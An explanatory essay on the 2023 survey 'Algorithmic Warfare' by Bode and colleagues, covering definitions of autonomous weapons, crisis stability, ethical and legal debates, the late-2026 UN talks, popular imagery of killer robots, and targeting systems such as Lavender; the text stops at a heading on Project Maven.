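# The survey of research on algorithmic warfare by Bode, Huelss, Nadibaidze, Qiao-Franco and Watts

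## What the survey is and what it covers

*Algorithmic Warfare: Taking Stock of a Research Programme* is a review article about how social scientists study the use of algorithms in war. Its authors, Ingvild Bode, Hendrik Huelss, Anna Nadibaidze, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Tom F.A. Watts, are scholars of International Relations. Citations often leave out Qiao-Franco. The article came out online on 1 October 2023 and opens "The Algorithmic Turn in Security and Warfare", a special issue of the journal *Global Society* (volume 38, issue 1, 2024, pages 1–23).

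Ingvild Bode directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark and led AutoNorms, a project on weaponised AI and international norms that ran from 2020 to 2025, according to the center's profile of her. The European Research Council funded AutoNorms, and the funding statement for *Algorithmic Warfare* names the same grant. An early career fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, supported Watts's contribution. A Center for War Studies record (2026) also lists all five as members of AutoPractices, a follow-on project about keeping weapons under human control. So all five take part in the debates the survey covers. At least eleven of the roughly 140 items in its reference list have one or more of them as authors, which is normal in a small field but means the survey is written from a particular point of view.

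### What counts as algorithmic warfare

The survey defines algorithmic warfare as the integration of algorithms into international armed conflict, explicitly including automated, autonomous and AI technologies. An algorithm is a set of steps a computer follows to turn an input into an output. The definition does not require a weapon. "International" should probably be read loosely. Lawyers use "international armed conflict" for wars between states, but the survey's references include a UN panel's report on Libya and an article on the war in Yemen.

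Most of the public debate has been about the narrower subject of autonomous weapon systems, which campaigners call "killer robots". The survey's second note describes such a system as one able to make targeting "decisions" (the survey's quotation marks) without immediate human intervention, whether or not it uses AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) uses a similar definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross: a weapon system that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Under either definition, the system must be a weapon and must select its target without human intervention. Much military software lacks one or both of these features.

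In an air defence system, radar picks up an object in the sky, software works out whether it is a threat, and a launcher fires an interceptor. Crews can run many of these systems in a mode where a person approves each launch, or in a mode where the system fires unless somebody stops it. The same system may therefore be an autonomous weapon in one mode but not the other, with no change to its hardware or code. The survey treats it as part of algorithmic warfare in both modes. According to Bode (2020), in *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*, more than 130 systems already in use, such as air defence systems and loitering munitions, could track targets autonomously. This figure is not a count of autonomous weapons, because tracking a target falls well short of attacking it.

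A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target. Manufacturers say that a person must assess and authorise each strike. Bode and her colleagues are not so sure, citing a 2023 report in which Bode and Watts found that the marketing material seems to point to a latent ability to strike without that prior assessment. These drones fall into the narrower category only if the ability exists and an army switches it on. An outsider can hardly tell, because this depends on the software settings and how the crew uses them. A researcher who works with the broader term can study the drone without settling this first.

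Target-recommendation software is the clearest example of what the narrower term leaves out. It is a kind of decision support system, which gathers and analyses data to help military staff make decisions, though a person formally makes them. The best-known examples are Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which draw on satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. The software proposes a target, an officer approves it, and an ordinary bomb with no autonomy may then strike it. Because the software isn't a weapon and a human approves the target, it doesn't count as an autonomous weapon, however much its proposal shaped the outcome. Nadibaidze and colleagues think the focus on autonomous weapons has overshadowed such uses, which might matter more. They also distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software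 strengthens human judgement, which it seems to weaken in some cases.

*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), which takes the military as its main example, argues for dropping the term "AI" from debates as far as possible and naming the exact system, with its particular benefits and risks. That argument applies at least as well to "algorithmic warfare" because the term is so broad. It covers Lavender, and it would also cover DART, a planning tool that the US military developed in the late 1980s to organise the transport of personnel and supplies, once somebody used it in a conflict. Hardly any statement about danger or legality will be true of both. The term works as the heading for a survey, where leaving something out is worse than including too much, but it is nearly useless in a claim about risk unless the claim names the system.

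### Automated, autonomous and AI-based

People use these three words loosely, and the survey's definition contains all of them.

An automated system follows a sequence of actions that programmers fixed in advance. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of software that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. With fuel for two hours at 800 kilometres an hour, the answer is always 1,600 kilometres. Roboticists reserve "autonomous" for more sophisticated systems, roughly machines that choose among actions according to what their sensors detect. "AI-based" describes how the software came to behave as it does. Nadibaidze and colleagues borrow a definition of AI as computational techniques that "extract statistical patterns from large datasets". Developers adjust the system's parameters in response to feedback, and this process produces its behaviour.

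Nobody wrote down the rule that a trained model follows, so it is often hard to work out why a given input led to a given output. This is what people mean when they call such a model a "black box". This difference from older computers is more important than the one the Royal Australian Air Force describes in introducing a text on the subject, which is that the new machines do not always give the same output for the same input. That is true of some of them, but a trained model whose parameters no longer change can give the same output every time.

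Autonomy and AI are therefore separate properties. For example, an air defence battery in automatic mode can fire by itself using rules that engineers wrote decades ago, while a machine learning system that recommends targets cannot fire.

The survey, written in 2023, covers older forms of automation as well as machine learning. This looks deliberate, since another version of the abstract lists "algorithms, machine learning, and artificial intelligence" but not automation. The survey's first note explains that automated and autonomous systems can both perform some tasks without human input once activated. It adds that when armed forces build either kind into targeting, they create similar problems for human control, because both make the whole system more complex. Human control here means people's ability to understand, direct and stop a use of force in which machines take part.

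The brief note does not spell out how complexity leads to a loss of control. When a crew hands a task to software, it no longer sees first-hand how the task is done. The automated parts also form a chain, in which the classifier uses the radar software's output and the threat ranking uses the classifier's. The operator at the end sees a symbol on a screen and has perhaps a few seconds. That is too little time to examine the rules behind the symbol, so it makes little difference to the operator whether people wrote those rules or a training process produced them.

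The argument holds for the operator, but it is weaker for other people who need to exercise control. An engineer who tests a rule-based system before its use, or an investigator who reconstructs a bad strike afterwards, can in principle trace the output back through the rules. With a black box, they often can't. A year later, two of the survey's authors chose a narrower scope in a report by Nadibaidze and colleagues, which excluded the automated and computerised tools that armed forces have had for decades and covered only "learning" algorithms. A shorter list of systems suited the report, but the choice also suggests that the similarity between automation and AI has limits.

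### Where the term comes from

The phrase was applied to domestic security before it was applied to the battlefield. In 2009 the geographer Louise Amoore published "Algorithmic War", an article about how the war on terror had moved into everyday life at home, particularly through software that looked for suspicious associations in data on people who crossed borders or rode the subway. *Securing with algorithms* (Amoore and Raley, 2017) covers the related topics of intelligence gathering, "smart" borders and predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will occur or who will commit it).

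The Pentagon used a version of the phrase in an official title in April 2017, when it set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. The Belfer Center recounts that the team was set up to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of big data and machine learning. Other armed forces took up the expression, often with some excitement. Layton (2018) wrote in *Algorithmic Warfare* about how to apply AI to warfighting, and the Royal Australian Air Force presents it with a forecast of "machine-speed hyperwar and massed intelligent swarms".

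In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), Lucy Suchman, who works in the social study of technology, used the Pentagon's term "algorithmic warfare" to criticize the Pentagon. She argued that evidence was mounting that American claims of precision in counterterrorism killings were false. If they were, automating the analysis of surveillance data under the name of AI could only make matters worse, in operations that were "at once discriminatory and indiscriminate" in their targeting and accountable to nobody. The two adjectives are compatible if "discriminatory" refers to which groups of people come under suspicion and "indiscriminate" to the failure to tell fighters from civilians within those groups.

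Bode and colleagues adopted an existing term, but their definition keeps only part of its earlier meaning. It excludes borders and policing, Amoore's subject, unless they are part of an armed conflict, and it adds rule-based automation, although the Pentagon team was seeking machine learning. The definition is also neutral about whether algorithmic warfare is good or bad, so Layton and Suchman could both accept it despite their other disagreements. The survey mentions a neighbouring research project that uses the term, Utrecht University's *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare*, and Watts and Ølgaard (2026) still use it in *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

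### The special issue

The special issue shares its title with a conference that AutoNorms and its home institution held online in January 2022. Bode had won 58,800 Danish kroner for the event. Its stated purpose, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *The Algorithmic Turn in Security and Warfare* (2021), was to get social scientists from different disciplines talking to each other. "Algorithmic turn" refers to the way machine learning is reshaping social, business, legal and political life. The Center for War Studies' invitation, *The Algorithmic Turn in Security and Warfare*, listed borders, surveillance and predictive policing alongside weapons. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, gave a keynote on the ethics of military AI. According to IRW, a research group at Utrecht University, she argued that armed forces concentrate on the know-how of new technology and neglect the "know-what",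 and that this will probably loosen restraint on harm.

The published special issue of *Global Society*, which runs to 155 pages, kept some of that wider range. The article directly after the survey, Garcia (2024), *Algorithms and Decision-Making in Military Artificial Intelligence*, is about law and fits the survey's definition. It argues that states wrote the existing rules for hardware and now face problems of software. An article by Lauren Gould, Marijn Hoijtink, Martine Jaarsma and Jack Davies appears to fall outside the definition. It examines the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, a Dutch army unit that first met in March 2020, a week after the country's first lockdown, to collect and model online information about the pandemic. The unit did this work without an armed conflict or a legal basis. The defence ministry's own lawyers issued warnings, but the unit carried on for eight months,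 until the newspaper *NRC* exposed it.

The four researchers worked from more than 400 internal documents released under the Dutch freedom of information law. By IRW's account, they conclude that the unit held off its critics through informality, entrepreneurial habits and constant appeals to experiment, and that such habits also expand military surveillance and targeting elsewhere. The files are unusually good evidence for the first conclusion but only suggestive for the second, since they come from one unit in one country, and that unit never chose a target. Still, the case is a fair reason for not applying the survey's definition too strictly, because an army may develop and get used to its data tools well before it uses them in war.

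### Four debates and two aims

The survey sorts the research into four debates. One is about how algorithms in weapons and command posts affect strategic stability, a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or to escalate a crisis. Another is about morality and ethics, mainly whether it can be right to leave killing to a machine.

The third debate covers both the laws and the norms of war. The law is mainly international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It requires armed forces to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian property (distinction), to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage (proportionality), and to take feasible steps to spare civilians (precautions in attack). The authors use "norm" to mean a standard of what counts as appropriate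 conduct, whether or not it is written into law. Norms can grow out of practices, which are patterned ways of doing things, such as how crews operate an air defence system. International Relations scholars are therefore interested in operating routines that a lawyer might pass over.

The fourth debate is about popular imaginaries, which are widely shared pictures of what a technology is and will become. People draw these pictures from fiction, media and official speech. The reference list includes work on *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*, and a survey experiment on whether science fiction affects what people think of "killer robots".

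*Algorithmic Warfare* has two stated aims. The first is to give scholars in International Relations and beyond a critical review of developments in these technologies and the theories researchers use to study them. The second is to set out open questions that could move the field towards a more interdisciplinary agenda. The literature is broad enough to support one. It includes work by roboticists and lawyers, a report in which Human Rights Watch calls for a ban on killer robots, and official papers from Russia and the United States. In one of these, from 2018, the US government argued that the same emerging technologies could bring humanitarian benefits.

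## The positions on stability, ethics and law

### Machine speed in a crisis

Strategic stability weakens when a state believes that whoever fires first will win. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons would have this effect. Drawing on Cold War lessons and on experience with remotely controlled drones, they expect the weapons to spread easily, set off an arms race and make crises harder to contain. Michael Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019) examines the same danger, concentrating on how fast autonomous weapons act and how little control people keep over what the weapons do in battle. Horowitz adds that their opaque programming leaves both sides unsure what the weapons can do.

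A hypothetical case shows how speed and opacity combine. Two navies, North and South, face each other in a narrow strait. Both have switched their ships' air defences to automatic mode because the crews would have well under a minute to react to an anti-ship missile. North is also flying armed drones programmed to attack any launcher that fires on its forces.

1. A Northern reconnaissance drone loses its satellite signal and drifts towards a Southern destroyer. Nobody intended this.
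2. Five seconds later the destroyer's software compares the drone's course and height with its stored threat profiles, finds a match and fires an interceptor.
3. Northern sensors detect a launch from an enemy deck. In the first seconds an interceptor heading for a drone looks much like a missile heading for a frigate. The Northern software fires interceptors of its own and sends the armed drones at the launcher.
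4. The Southern software registers several launches and a group of drones turning inwards. This fits its first classification, so it engages everything in the sector, including a helicopter with a crew.
5. About forty seconds after the drone went astray, both captains finish reading their first alert. Each reports to the capital that the enemy has opened fire, and both reports are true.

Both systems followed their rules, and each might have passed every test its owner could devise. The fault came from how they interacted, which neither navy could test because neither had the other's software. *Computer Says War*, which introduces a set of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, describes two ways AI could enter that decision, through automated self-defence of this kind or through software that advises.

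The usual real-world parallel comes from financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another. A futures exchange in Chicago helped stop the fall by automatically pausing trading for five seconds, but rival armed forces have no equivalent body above them that could impose a pause.

A person who knew that drones sometimes drift could have broken the chain at step 2. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did something similar when he correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Altmann, writing for a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, draws the lesson that "slow is good". But a crew that waits when the object really is a missile may lose its ship. Navies built the automatic mode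 because of this risk, which a general appeal to slow down doesn't address.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes confidence-building measures, the Cold War practice of agreeing on contacts and rules that make accidents less likely. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The article also suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the 1972 deal in which the American and Soviet navies promised not to harass each other at sea. In the strait, such an agreement might require both sides to limit how many shots a system can fire before a person must confirm. The weak point is verification, because a captain can see whether another ship's guns are trained on him but can't see its software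 settings, which its owner can change in a minute.

Unmanned weapons can also calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The drone was remotely controlled, but the same reasoning would apply to an autonomous one. But a government that expects a mild response may also send drones where it would not send a pilot.

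Most of the evidence in this debate consists of scenarios. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys constructs five scenarios for a confrontation between the United States and an adversary. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis* (2020) argues that autonomous weapons would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and Russia. Scenarios can show that a chain of events is possible but not how often it would happen, so the case for alarm rests on that possibility and the very high stakes. The stakes are highest in nuclear command, control and communications. In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) calls putting AI into those systems the most serious long-term risk.

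### Whether there is an AI arms race

Justin Haner and Denise Garcia wrote in 2019 that an arms race in autonomous weapons was under way, led by the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union. They expected the technology to spread quickly, including to terrorists and authoritarian rulers, while public debate lagged far behind. Heather Roff argued the same year that the AI "arms race" isn't one, because AI is a broad set of techniques with mostly civilian uses, and leading in AI research is not the same as stockpiling weapons. She also thought the label was dangerous because governments that believe they are in a race may act as if they are.

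Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, argued in "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory" (2021) that military spending on AI did not fit the usual definition of an arms race. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals who expand their forces or budgets abnormally fast in response to each other. Scharre estimated that AI then accounted for less than one percent of the American defence budget, far too little to meet that definition. His estimate is now old, and the argument would need a current figure to apply today.

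The two camps agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Scharre accepts that competition could lead armed forces to cut short their testing and field unsafe systems, and that each side's faster weapons could push the other to speed up too. Haner and Garcia have much the same fears. Their remaining disagreement is partly about terminology, though the choice of term has effects. RAND complains that exaggerated forecasts dominate the discussion, such as Vladimir Putin's remark in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Altmann argued against racing on the grounds that nobody had autonomous weapons yet, so no state could say it needed them because its rivals had them. That argument no longer holds now that such weapons are causing alarm in several wars.

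### Whether machines could fight more lawfully

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has often cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. He argues that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, rage or a wish for revenge. In his view, a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain, even if the delay leads to its destruction.

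Arkin also expects machines to avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. In 1988, for example, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them while the ship's system recorded it climbing. The case is a problem for the view that a human decision is a safeguard in itself.

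His proposed design includes an "ethical governor", which checks each planned attack against rules drawn from the law of war and blocks any that would break them. He asks that the machine do better than human soldiers in the same situation, not that it be perfect. In *The Future of War*, Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) consider whether such weapons, which make decisions within an ethics-based code, could make warfare more ethical.

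The governor can only be as good as the information it receives. The rule "do not attack civilians" is easy to write, but in many wars fighters wear no uniform and differ from a shepherd with a rifle only in what they are doing and why. Another weakness is that Arkin's comparison with a frightened infantryman fits only some missions. The operator of a remotely controlled drone is in no physical danger either, so the benefit of not fearing for one's life comes from taking people off the battlefield, which an army can do without autonomy.

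*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) objects to the standard itself. It argues that ethical conduct in war requires more than technical compliance, because commanders often face choices in which every option does harm, and a person has to answer for the one taken. It also distinguishes traceability from accountability. Investigators may learn from a log exactly which component misread the shepherd and still have nobody to blame or punish, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. This is a serious objection to letting a machine make the final choice, but it doesn't address Arkin's claim about civilian deaths. If the machine did kill fewer civilians, a critic would have to explain why clearer blame is worth the extra deaths.

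### Human dignity

The dignity argument tries to explain this. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, argued in 2012 that taking a life is arbitrary unless a human has considered the particular case, much as a court sentence would be arbitrary if no judge had considered it. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, held that an algorithm treats its target as a data point, and that the target cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity because no human is there. Garcia, in her article for the special issue, likewise describes growing dehumanisation as pattern-recognising technologies reduce people to data.

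In 2019, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer gave campaigners a tactical reason to prefer the argument from dignity. The campaign against killer robots had relied heavily on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Better sensors could one day make that claim false, but they would not weaken an argument from dignity. Seven years of progress in image recognition have made this advice look sound, although machines still recognise a rifle much more easily than an intention to surrender.

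Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, doubts that appeals to dignity can support the case against autonomous weapons. Victims of artillery shells, mines and bombs dropped from high altitude cannot appeal to anybody either. If a bomber crew that never sees its victims does not violate their dignity, he sees no reason why an autonomous weapon should. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of the weapons imagine a human soldier who deliberates and feels compassion, while real soldiers under fire often do neither.

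Defenders of the dignity argument can answer Birnbacher that somebody on the bomber's side decided to attack and could have refused. Somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, but that person may not know whom it will kill, or when. How much this matters depends on what the weapon replaces. It matters a good deal if the alternative is a sniper or a drone operator who would have watched the individual, much less if the alternative is a barrage, and not at all if the target is an incoming missile. So the dignity argument seems to support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it is a poor basis for banning all autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross drew a similar line in 2021, when it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, along with unpredictable ones, and restricting the rest.

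Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, separates the question of whether the weapons are repugnant from whether their repugnance means international law should prohibit them. The debate tends to merge these questions, but separating them is useful because a ban also has to be workable.

*Encoding the Enemy* (2023), by Jeremy Moses and co-authors in *Global Society*, examines the politics of "ethical" algorithmic war. It cites Arkin's book on governing lethal robots and Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy. It also cites work on Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on about 1.7 million judgements by ordinary people on everyday moral questions. Delphi illustrates the difficulty of building ethics into machines, because its verdicts depended on whom its makers had asked.

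The same difficulty is more serious with a weapon. Before an ethical governor can protect civilians, someone has to encode who counts as an enemy, and that is a political decision that greater accuracy cannot settle. Politicians also tell human soldiers who the enemy is, as Arkin could reply, but a soldier can come to doubt what they are told, and calling the weapon "ethical" may discourage everyone else from doubting the description it was given.

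### Three positions on the law

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in 2013 that existing law can deal with autonomous weapons and that a ban would fail. They reasoned that weapons become autonomous gradually, so treaty drafters would struggle to define how much autonomy to forbid, and that the states with the most to gain from the weapons would refuse to join or would cheat. They added that if the weapons turned out to spare civilians, a ban would lead to more deaths. They preferred to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, to have lawyers review each new weapon, and to let shared standards develop gradually from the practice of responsible armed forces.

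The 2018 American paper gives the most concrete examples for this position. Munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves leave fewer live explosives for civilians to find. Better software can show commanders where civilians are. A robot under attack can wait in situations where soldiers may have to shoot back at once. These benefits are real, but several come from software that never selects a target, which a treaty on autonomous weapons could exempt. Weapons reviews also offer less protection than the term suggests, because each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and only a minority of states are known to conduct reviews at all.

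Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch wants a new treaty, and finds a legal basis for it in the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention. Where no specific rule applies, the clause refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Docherty argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons would meet neither standard, since machines have no compassion and much of the public, along with many experts and governments, rejects them. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit anything by itself or only reminds states that an act is not permitted just because no rule forbids it. Opinion polls also make the appeal to public conscience look stronger than it is. Horowitz found in a 2016 survey experiment that Americans became significantly more willing to develop such weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were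 doing so.

Garcia makes the same demand for a different reason. She fears "immoral codes", her term for instructions to target and kill people, and wants international rules updated to prohibit killing outside human oversight. Her contrast between law made for hardware and weapons made of software fits treaties about particular objects, because inspectors can count landmines but a software update gives them no object to count. The contrast fits the general principles less well, since the duty to spare civilians never depended on what a weapon is made of. Anderson and Waxman could accept everything Garcia says about software and still deny that the principles are out of date.

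In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), Bode and Huelss argue that the legal and ethical debate overlooks how the weapons themselves may shape norms. Their book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) develops this argument and distinguishes a legal order, the rules that states have formally accepted, from a normative order, whatever people treat as appropriate in practice. New standards can arise in the normative order without a treaty and without the "general practice accepted as law" that customary law requires.

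Bode and Huelss use armed drones as their precedent. No treaty forbids drones as a category. After some states acquired them, those states began to regard targeted killing outside conventional battlefields as acceptable, a marked departure from earlier understandings. The governments involved justified the strikes with competing interpretations of basic legal terms, such as "imminent", which governs when a state may use force in self-defence against a threat. Bode and Huelss argue that, as a result, states agree less about the content of core rules than they did ten years earlier, although nobody rewrote the rules. They expect autonomous weapons to do similar damage, and say that air defence systems already have, by setting a standard for what counts as meaningful human control. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, published in E-International Relations, attributes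 the problem less to the novelty of autonomy than to the acceptance of small steps that weaken human control.

This argument explains why waiting for a treaty isn't neutral, but it is hard to predict from it which way a norm will move. The book's own historical cases include chemical weapons, which armies used on a huge scale in the First World War. Their use produced revulsion, and states then stigmatised and banned them. States banned blinding lasers, by contrast, before the weapons were fully operational. Practice matters in all these cases, but whether it leads to acceptance or disgust must depend on something else, perhaps on who the victims are and whether the public ever sees them. To show that a crew's habit has become a norm, a researcher also needs evidence that people regard it as proper, not merely convenient.

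Bode and Huelss agree with the American lawyers Anderson and Waxman that standards for these weapons grow out of what armed forces do. Anderson and Waxman welcome this as the way good rules develop, while Bode and Huelss worry that nobody deliberates about the result.

### The UN talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. Its 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference. Before the conference, Travers (2026) reported in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that the parties would consider what could form the basis of a future instrument. They agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries had objected to the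 word "negotiate".

The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Farge (2026) reported for Reuters that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement, while the Stop Killer Robots coalition called it watered-down.

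Those who think existing law suffices have lost little. A non-binding document that restates the principles of distinction and proportionality for autonomous weapons would suit them well. Thöni told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons humanitarian law already allows states to forbid, and which they can only regulate. That question starts from present law, though the answer could go beyond it.

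Support for a new treaty has grown. In September 2020, according to the campaign's count in Bode and Huelss, just over 65 parties had endorsed group statements calling for a binding instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority of 100 cannot overrule one opponent. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to start a process outside the convention. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and obtained strong treaties that the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably lack the same three countries, at least at first. It might still stigmatise the weapons, roughly as Docherty's appeal to public conscience would lead one to hope.

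If Bode and Huelss are right, what armed forces do during the two years matters as much as the text. They will keep using weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East while diplomats look for wording, and each practice that draws no objection makes the next one easier to defend. The instrument could even strengthen this effect if states define human control by what their current systems allow, because that would turn existing practice into an international standard.

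## Killer robots or decision support systems

### The Terminator and public opinion

The survey's fourth debate is about how popular portrayals of intelligent machines affect what people fear, study and regulate. The best-known portrayal comes from the *Terminator* films, in which a computer network called Skynet turns on its makers and sends humanoid robots to kill the survivors. News articles about the UN talks often carry images of these robots. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reports the criticisms that super-intelligent villains distract from the more ordinary ways people use AI, and that stories about machines with wills of their own leave out the officials and companies that build the real ones.

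Both complaints assume that the films make people afraid. Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode complicated this in 2023 by comparing the first two *Terminator* films with the written statements that the United States submitted to the UN talks between 2014 and 2022. In the second film, a reprogrammed Terminator protects a boy, obeys his orders and shoots with superhuman precision. The United States described autonomous weapons in similar terms, as machines that would keep people from harm, carry out their commanders' wishes and hit targets more accurately. Watts and Bode call this the story of the "machine guardian", and conclude that the films can serve opponents of regulation as well as supporters. The parallel doesn't show that diplomats got the idea from the films, because any government defending a weapon would probably call it protective, obedient and accurate.

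Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the effect on the public in an experiment published in 2018. They write in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so that they had science fiction in mind when giving their opinion. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

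Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. Answering the film questions first increased this opposition, but only among the keenest fans. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter concluded that people dislike the weapons themselves and that campaigners haven't frightened them by using the label.

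That seems right about the name. The result for fans is weaker evidence, because nobody assigned people at random to watch *The Terminator*, and fans may differ from other people in many ways. A few survey questions also expose people to very little science fiction compared with decades of films. If nearly everyone already thinks of the Terminator when they hear about armed robots, reminding them of it will change nothing.

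Asking people directly doesn't solve this. In the winter of 2022–2023, Bode and three of her colleagues from the survey asked about 500 adults each in France, India, Japan and the United States whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulating weaponised AI. Some 57 percent of the Indians and 51 percent of the Americans said it had, but when asked how, 50 percent of the Indians and 42 percent of the Americans said they didn't know. Bode and colleagues therefore made no firm judgement about the effect on attitudes to regulation. They noticed that many respondents worried about malicious people or faulty machines rather than a robot uprising, and suggested that the Terminator might matter less than most writers assume.

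All this evidence is about the general public, but the claim that imagery steers research and regulation is about a few thousand scholars, campaigners, journalists and diplomats. It could be true even if films didn't change voters' minds. Carpenter reported an earlier survey that also found no effect of the label "killer robots" on opinion, but thought the label did seem to affect how the media covered the campaign. Such imagery and labels may therefore affect which subjects get attention rather than what people think of them.

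### The call to look elsewhere

The explicit call to look beyond killer robots comes from Watts and Ølgaard's handbook chapter, published in March 2026. They compare popular pictures of military AI with its use in Gaza and Ukraine, find important differences, and ask researchers to consider how these pictures may distort their work. They also want more research on how armed forces use AI-enabled decision support systems, "rather than solely" on killer robots. This is a modest request, since "solely" leaves autonomous weapons on the agenda.

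The US National Security Agency had a real system called Skynet, and its history supports their argument. It was a decision support system, which somebody watching for humanoid robots would have missed. As Nadibaidze and colleagues describe it, the software searched phone records from Pakistan for people who moved and made calls like couriers for terrorist groups, and gave each person a score. Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, received a high score because he travelled to meet militants he was reporting on. The system had few confirmed couriers to learn from, and a journalist's phone records can look much like a courier's. Scores like these helped inform drone strikes, though probably as only one source among several.

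### From surveillance data to an approved target in Gaza

Lavender, a system Israel has used to list suspected militants, is the best-documented case in the 2024 report by Nadibaidze and colleagues. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from an investigation that the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published in April 2024, based on anonymous sources inside the Israeli military. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not independently verify the investigation.

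According to these sources, the process begins with surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants. Developers trained Lavender on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software looks for people who share their characteristics. It rates how likely each person is to be a militant on a scale from 1 to 100. A person must decide how high a rating puts someone on the target list, so the length of the list is partly a human choice.

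For the first two weeks of the war, intelligence staff checked samples of the list against other information. When a check found 90 percent of a sample to be correct, the checking stopped and staff treated the list as "an order". An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Another program, Where's Daddy, then used phone locations to show when the target had gone home.

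*The Guardian* reported that Lavender had identified 37,000 people. If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of them were not militants, not counting relatives and neighbours who were in the building. Checking that the target is male would catch only the errors in which the software had picked a woman.

The Israel Defense Forces replied in June 2024 that Lavender and Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, are "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets. This contradicts the investigation less than it appears to, because an analyst who approves a name after looking at it for 20 seconds has formally identified a target. The disagreement is over what the analysts did before approving names, which only the army's records could settle.

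By its own count, the Israeli army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or more than 400 a day. A colonel told *The Jerusalem Post* that AI had for the first time let the army find new targets faster than it could attack them.

The software does not account for all the destruction that followed, because the army reportedly changed its rules at the same time. Before October 2023 it had reserved the "human target" category for senior commanders. Afterwards it included every suspected operative and accepted many more civilian deaths per strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues attribute the outcome to the combination of people, rules and machines. The software and the looser rules probably depended on each other, since an army that may bomb any suspected fighter at home soon runs out of names if analysts have to find each one by hand.

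### Maven, from drone video to the war in Iran

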